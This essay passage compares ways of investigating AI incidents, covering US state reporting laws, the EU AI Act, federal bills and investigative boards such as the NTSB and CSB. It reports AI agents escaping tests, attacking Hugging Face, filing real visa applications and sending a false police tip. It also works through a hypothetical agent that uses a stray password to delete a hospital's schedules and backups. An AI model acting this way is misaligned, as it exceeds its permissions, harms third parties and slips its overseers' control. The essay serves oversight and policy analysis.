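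OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force in July, and their shorter deadlines would not have helped with an incident outside the definition the laws share.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
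| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Agency involved | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |

The New York office can also write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it may be able to clarify what companies must report. Illinois will require yearly independent audits to check whether companies comply with the law, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the audits start in 2028. Auditors might notice weaknesses that could lead to an incident, but their job is not to investigate incidents.

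### Reporting is not investigating

A California incident report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and say whether the company was using the model internally. OpenAI's voluntary disclosure, published on its website on July 21, contained more than the law would have required if it had applied.

The CSB can send investigators to check what a chemical company reports. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the reports it receives, but does not give it similar powers to check whether they are accurate or complete. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. The office's first annual report to the legislature on these incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

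The European Union's rules combine a duty to report with stronger powers for the regulator. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. These developers must track serious incidents and report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities without undue delay.

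The act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is broader than California's definition because it does not require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But it also requires actual harm, so it could miss an agent that escaped from a test and was caught before it harmed anything.

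Article 73 sets separate rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps employers choose whom to hire. The provider must normally report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider itself must then investigate the incident and take corrective action.

The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and appoint independent experts to help. If it used these powers after an incident, the investigation would resemble one by HSE, because in both cases the investigator also enforces the rules. But the Commission does not have to use them. GovAI notes that EU law does not require an independent outside investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they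 learn with the rest of the industry.

### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but it found the real one when the practice version failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later, the task force held its first formal meeting and assigned Emil Michael, the Department of War's head of research and engineering, to work out how companies should report incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). In early November, Hoefer still described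 the federal system as one the government was building.

The day after that meeting, three federal agencies that work on technical standards and cybersecurity published practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agents' unauthorized internet access in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, would very probably have qualified. The agencies also want to hear about near misses.

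But the practices are voluntary, and the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Under these practices, the company also does the investigating. It should preserve its logs, reconstruct what the agents did and look for root causes before it restarts the system. OpenAI could follow all of this advice and still decide for itself whether its managers had responded properly in May.

Immediate disclosure also depends on quick detection. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, but the company did not discover this until late September. It told the police in early October. With better monitoring, it might have told them two months earlier, while a stricter deadline would have saved a few days at most.

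Hoefer also warns that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. Dutch law addresses this by keeping statements to the safety board out of court. Without similar protection, a company's lawyers may advise it to report as little as possible.

### Britain's inspectors for self-driving vehicles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles, which rely on AI. The inspectors' purpose will be to help reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. The act gives them legal powers to obtain evidence, so they will not need a manufacturer's consent, unlike METR and Redwood, which needed OpenAI's.

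The inspectors have probably not started work yet. Their job is to investigate incidents involving vehicles authorized under the act, and the government has planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. If a self-driving vehicle killed someone in a trial before then, the police would probably lead the investigation.

The transport secretary appoints the inspectors but is also responsible for authorizing the vehicles. An inspector who concluded that a car's software should never have been on the road would therefore be criticizing a decision made in the transport secretary's name. Britain's rail investigators also answer to the transport secretary, but a separate regulator oversees railway safety.

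## Where could AI incident investigation be placed?

Britain's vehicle inspectors will not be able to investigate an AI agent that breaks out of a developer's test and into another company's systems. A government that wanted someone to investigate such incidents could choose between four arrangements:

- a stand-alone board that investigates only AI incidents;
- a multi-sector board with an AI unit;
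- an AI regulator that investigates incidents as well as enforcing rules;
- a regulator's inquiry under an independent chair, as at Buncefield.

### An agent deletes a hospital's schedules

In a hypothetical incident, a developer is testing a new model as an agent that maintains software. The agent runs on computers that the developer rents from a cloud provider. It runs short of storage space and finds a password in a shared folder, where one of the cloud provider's engineers left it after fixing a fault. The password gives access to far more than the engineer needed. The agent uses it to delete files that look unused but are a hospital's surgery schedules. The hospital kept its backup in the same cloud account, so the agent deletes that too. The hospital has to cancel 200 operations, but nobody is injured.

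All three organizations contributed to the incident. The developer let the agent delete files without asking anyone, the cloud provider's engineer left a password with broad access unsecured, and the hospital had no separate backup. Suppose also that, three months earlier, a federal AI office had reviewed the developer's plans for the test and raised no objection.

Each organization also has only part of the evidence. The developer has the model and a transcript of what the agent did. The cloud provider has records of who used the password, but it erases them after 30 days. The hospital knows when the schedules vanished and what happened to its patients, but it probably suspects criminals. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, expect information about AI incidents to be scattered in this way. They compare AI with farm pesticides,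 where information about harm comes from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and many government agencies.

### A stand-alone AI board

In 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University recommended an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and suggest improvements. It had looked at transport, where investigative boards already do this. CSET found only two organizations actively collecting public reports of AI incidents, and no significant American legislation on reporting them.

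Arnold and Llerena made a more detailed proposal in the *Guardian* in September 2026, shortly after METR and Redwood Research reported on the Hugging Face incident. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. It would have the staff and money to examine AI systems, and could work with outside experts such as METR. They model it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has subpoena power and can rely on aircraft operators to preserve wreckage and records.

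They would also limit the new body. It would open a case only when a clear trigger was met and investigate only that incident, and the law would protect certain confidential information. One agency would have priority, so that a company would not face several investigations of the same event.

Whether the board investigated the hospital case would depend on the trigger chosen. California's definition would probably exclude the incident, because it counts losing control of a model only if that kills or injures someone. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House, lists loss of control without that condition, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. The FRONTIER Act would not create an investigative board, but a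 law that did could use the same definition.

The board could then order all three organizations to keep their records, as long as it heard about the incident before the cloud provider's 30-day retention period ended. It could subpoena the transcript and the password records. It would also need to run the model, but a developer could argue that a power to compel "documents and testimony" doesn't cover the model itself. Congress could avoid this argument by explicitly including access to models in the law.

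Limiting the investigation to the incident would protect the developer from a general search of its files, but defining the incident too narrowly could hide underlying causes. If a similar agent had used a stray password in an earlier test and nobody had followed it up, the developer might say that this was a separate event. A chemical company made a similar argument against the CSB's subpoenas after a release in 2015, and lost on appeal. A new law could prevent this dispute by stating that investigations cover earlier warnings.

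The board could freely criticize the federal AI office for not objecting to the test, because the board had no part in that decision. It might publish the basic facts within about three months, as the CSB did at Longview, and a full report in six to eighteen months. Under a law like the CSB's, the AI office would have to answer any recommendation within 180 days, but the developer, the cloud provider and the hospital would not. Congress could fairly easily extend the deadline to developers, because few companies build the most advanced models.

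### A multi-sector board with an AI unit

In the United States, the NTSB could take on an AI unit. It already investigates accidents involving aircraft, trains, ships, pipelines and road vehicles, and some of those vehicles use AI. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Two months later the board reported that the car's sensors had detected her about six seconds before the impact.

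The board published its conclusions in November 2019. The immediate failure was that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but the board also criticized Uber's safety management and Arizona's oversight of the tests. It recommended that the federal road safety regulator require companies to submit safety assessments before testing self-driving cars on public roads. The investigation took 20 months, but it covered the technology, the company and the regulators.

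The NTSB could not investigate the hospital case, because it involved no vehicle or pipeline. Congress would have to give it a much broader mandate, closer to that of the Dutch Safety Board. The NTSB could then open the case itself, and its AI unit could examine the agent while other investigators interviewed the hospital's staff. Investigators might ask why losing one set of files stopped surgery, which a board of AI specialists could easily treat as a side issue. The Dutch board's Citrix investigation was similarly broad, covering the software maker, the users and the national system of warnings.

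A multi-sector board could criticize both the federal AI office and any agency that was supposed to check the hospital's precautions. The public might wait longer for findings, since large Dutch investigations often take more than a year. If Congress copied the Dutch arrangements, organizations that received recommendations would be expected to report on their progress, and the board would publish their responses, but they would not have to follow the recommendations.

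The AI unit would probably be small. If a self-driving truck crashed in the same month as a major AI incident, the unit's few specialists might have to choose between the two cases. In a year without a major AI incident, though, they would still have useful work, which specialists at a stand-alone board might not.

A bipartisan bill in Congress would create a single review board for two related fields, cyber and AI, rather than for every sector. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the bill in November, after a series of technology outages, in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. Combining the fields makes sense for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which was both a cyberattack and a failure to control AI agents. But a board of cyber and AI specialists would still need help with the hospital.

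### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried a review board for cybersecurity, and a government department was able to dismiss all its members in a day. The R Street Institute's *The NTSB as a model for cybersecurity* had urged the country to consider "a wholly independent board" that would determine the probable cause of cyber intrusions. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022, was much less independent. President Biden created it by executive order, the Department of Homeland Security appointed its members from federal agencies and private companies, and it could not issue subpoenas.

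The board still did valuable work. In April 2024 it reported on how hackers linked to China had broken into Microsoft's systems and read the emails of senior American officials. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft cooperated with the board, although it was not required to.

In January 2025, the new administration dismissed all the board's members, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. The board was then investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies, and it never published a report on the break-ins.

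The Department of Homeland Security did not need to ask Congress before it dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board's members. A law establishing the board would not have fully protected it. The CSB has such a law, and the president has still left three of its five seats empty. But he has not been able to close the CSB, because Congress keeps funding it.

The lack of subpoena power would matter even if the members kept their seats. In the hospital case, such a board could ask the cloud provider for its password records, but the provider could refuse and then erase them. Congress could put the proposed cyber and AI board in a much stronger position by writing its subpoena power, its members' terms and its control over its own reports into the law.

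### An AI regulator that investigates

Several bills in Congress have proposed making a government department responsible for AI incidents. In 2024, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary in the same department to write the rules, receive incident reports and license the outside organizations that assess developers' models.

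The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is the bill that would give the clearest power to investigate. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote it in June, and two California Democrats joined him in August. It would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the Secretary could investigate, issue subpoenas and, after a hearing, fine a company up to $2 million for each violation. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a 30-day violation could cost a company up to $60 million.

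To encourage candour, the bill would also bar courts and agencies from using material against a developer if the developer created it only to prepare its report. This would not protect the agent's transcript in the hospital case, because the transcript existed before the report. Dutch law makes a similar distinction, but it also protects an engineer who admits a mistake in an interview. PolicyRisk describes protection only for a company's report.

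*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would give a regulator even more power. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to write a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not threaten national security. The developer would then have 24 hours to tell a government agency about any event that weakened a claim in that argument. The agency could test the model extensively and have some access to its internal workings. If it found a weakness at one developer, it could require every relevant developer to correct it, much as HSE did with fuel depots after Buncefield.

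Ortega supports the proposal by pointing to other dangerous industries, including aviation. But the aviation example is partly evidence against it, because Ortega would have one agency both make the rules and investigate incidents, while in aviation the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules and the NTSB investigates crashes. The proposal also covers only models that developers have released to the public, so it would not cover the hospital case, which began in a test.

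Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department could investigate the hospital case and subpoena the developer. The bill is about developers, so Congress would have to make sure that the subpoenas also reached the cloud provider and the hospital. If the department also had Ortega's powers, it could order this developer and others to keep agents away from stray passwords, and they would have to comply with the order rather than only respond to it.

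The department would be much less useful for explaining why its own office had not objected to the test. It might also tell the public very little before it announced a fine, unless the law required a report. Washington State took about six months to fine the Longview mill, and a prosecution could delay a full explanation for much longer, as it did after Buncefield.

Companies might also tell a regulator less. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power and healthcare, and found that few systems aim for both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to need opposite rules. But a regulator can run a separate system for learning. The FAA, for example, has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers.

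### Would the AI Safety Board have investigated incidents?

On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board. The board would mainly have been a regulator, although its name suggests an investigator like the NTSB. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would have been part of the Commerce Department and set enforceable technical standards and security controls.

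Developers of the most advanced models would have had to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety or security incidents to the board within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. But Roll Call describes no duty or power for the board to investigate those incidents.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, refused it. Cruz said that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of different state laws. His objection about authority would be much weaker against a board that could only investigate and recommend, because it would not control what companies may release.

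Warner has promised to keep pushing the bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). In July he had already introduced a different bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), to improve how the government tracks AI incidents and risks. Better tracking would help an investigator notice patterns, but someone would still have to find the causes.

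### A regulator's inquiry under an independent chair

A government could also leave most AI incidents to a regulator and appoint an independent chair for the most serious ones. This would be one way to carry out GovAI's recommendation for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. GovAI would include incidents during developers' training, testing or internal use of models, so the hospital case could qualify. It would probably count as a near miss even if a separate backup had saved the schedules.

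In the hospital case, the federal AI office would start the investigation and use its own legal powers to get the evidence. The Secretary of Commerce would then appoint a chair from outside the government, along with members who understood AI, cloud computing and hospitals. The chair would need to arrive quickly, because the cloud provider would erase its records after 30 days. Lord Newton joined the Buncefield investigation almost four weeks after it began, and a similar delay here would use up nearly all of that time. The AI office would already have chosen which records to save, even though its own decision was in question.

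The inquiry might report publicly within a few months, as the Buncefield inquiry did. The AI office could also act on the findings without waiting for the final report. GovAI recommends that developers plan how to fix the failures that led to an incident, that someone check whether they have done so, and that other companies learn the lessons. A regulator could make all three steps compulsory.

But an independent chair does not guarantee an honest account of the regulator. Newton's board completed its review of HSE and the Environment Agency, then closed and left the review with those two agencies. An AI inquiry could avoid this if the chair had the right to publish every chapter and the inquiry stayed open until all of them were published. The Secretary would also have to give up the power to dismiss the chair, or the inquiry could end as abruptly as the Cyber Safety Review Board's last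 investigation.

### How the options compare

The table assumes that Congress gives each body adequate legal powers, which the Cyber Safety Review Board never had.

| Option | Independence | Breadth | Expertise | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone AI board | Strong towards the AI regulator, but a small board is easy to starve of money | Covers AI developers well and the organizations they harm less well | Deepest knowledge of AI incidents, if the board can hire specialists | Can only recommend, though agencies must reply |
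| Multi-sector board with an AI unit | Strong, and a wider range of work makes closure harder | Covers the developer, the cloud provider, the hospital and their regulators | A small AI unit, with experienced investigators from other fields | Can only recommend, but can build on an existing reputation |
| AI regulator that investigates | Weak when its own decisions contributed | Mostly limited to the companies and rules it oversees | Sees models and safety plans before anything goes wrong | Can order changes and impose fines |
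| Regulator's inquiry under an independent chair | Depends on who controls the evidence and the final report | Depends on the terms of reference | The regulator's staff, with outside specialists | The regulator can act on the findings, if it accepts them |

### How AI incidents differ from chemical accidents

An AI developer has more control over the evidence than a chemical company does. The CSB's investigators can photograph a burst tank and send the steel to a laboratory. In the hospital case, most of the evidence about the agent would be on computers that the developer owned or rented, and an employee could erase it by accident. GovAI therefore recommends that the law specify which data developers must keep. It also wants more reliable ways to tell which agent took which action. These would have helped the hospital discover that an AI agent had deleted its schedules.

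The law would also have to cover the model. After the incident, the developer would reasonably want to retrain it immediately to prevent another deletion, but the investigators would need an unaltered copy.

With that copy of the model, investigators could run the hospital test a thousand times, with and without the stray password, and count how often the agent deleted files that did not belong to the developer. They could then change the agent's instructions and try again. After an explosion like the one at Texas City, investigators cannot rebuild the refinery and repeat the startup with a working level gauge. To rerun the hospital test, they would also need a good copy of the test environment and a lot of computing power.

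These experiments would be particularly useful because investigators often cannot determine why a model acted as it did by examining its internals. Ortega noted in 2025 that the available tools could not reliably explain why a system had produced a particular output. METR and Redwood could not run such experiments on the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI did not give them access to it.

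Expertise is also scarcer in AI. Someone who understands refinery equipment might work for an oil company, an engineering firm, an insurer or a university, but many of the people who understand how the most advanced AI models are built work for the few companies that build them. A board could borrow these people, but it would often be asking one developer's employees to judge a competitor. Wei and Heim consider incident investigation and analysis in AI immature, so new investigators would have fewer established methods to learn.

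Secrecy is also a bigger problem for AI incidents than for industrial accidents. An account of how a developer trained its model could help a competitor or a hostile government, whereas a description of a corroded tank rarely helps anyone build a dangerous one. Arnold and Llerena's legal protection for confidential information would let investigators read such material without publishing it. The investigators should decide what to omit from the report, instead of the developer having that power, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident.

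Unlike a burst tank, an AI model can keep running during the investigation. The developer in the hospital case might already be selling a version of the same model to thousands of customers. An investigator that could only recommend changes would have to persuade the developer to restrict the model, as the CSB had to persuade BP after Texas City.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would deal with this problem by giving emergency powers to someone other than the investigator. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system capable of causing catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). But 200 cancelled operations would probably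 not count as catastrophic harm, so for incidents like this a board would need a regulator that could act quickly on its warnings.

AI developers also replace their products much faster than chemical companies replace their plants. If the report on the hospital case took eighteen months, the developer might have retired the model before anyone read it. Findings about the model would then be less useful, but the lessons about passwords, backups and ignored warnings would stay useful for longer.

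### The case against a new body

One reason to wait is that nobody has settled what the body should investigate. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the incidents companies must report still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute expects similar trouble with the term "critical safety incident". An unclear definition is a serious problem for a law that punishes companies for failing to report, because they need to know exactly what it requires. It matters less for an investigator, which can have some discretion over which cases to take. The Dutch Safety Board, for example, chooses many of its cases without a precise definition of a serious accident.

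A new board would also compete with other parts of the government for the same few specialists. Under a plan the institute was discussing, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could release a model anyway if the center missed its deadline. The evaluations would therefore matter only if the center had enough staff and tools to finish them on time. If an AI board hired ten of the center's best people, more models might be released without a finished evaluation. Preventing an incident is better than explaining it afterwards, so this could be a net loss unless Congress paid for both the board and the center.

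Not every AI incident would need an AI board. The NTSB can investigate incidents with self-driving cars, and a health regulator may know more than AI specialists about a faulty diagnostic tool. A board for all AI incidents would overlap with both. But neither could easily investigate an agent that escaped from a test, and GovAI points to several such cases within a few months. In one, AI agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. A board could limit itself to the most advanced general-purpose models and leave most other incidents to existing bodies.

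Congress could also learn more about AI incidents without creating a permanent body. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety in November 2026. After an incident, the caucus plans to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers. This could be much faster than a formal investigation, and it costs very little. But a caucus cannot issue subpoenas, so a developer could give it incomplete answers, as OpenAI did with Greg Casar and his colleagues.

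The most practical objection to a new board is that it might take years to start. The CSB began work eight years after Congress passed the law creating it, and a similar delay for an AI board would be far worse because the technology changes so quickly. The Dutch Safety Board opened within months of its law, largely because it took over the staff of a transport board. An AI unit at the NTSB could likewise start with existing staff. A stand-alone board would have no investigators to take over, so Congress might want to require developers to preserve evidence even before it decides who will investigate.
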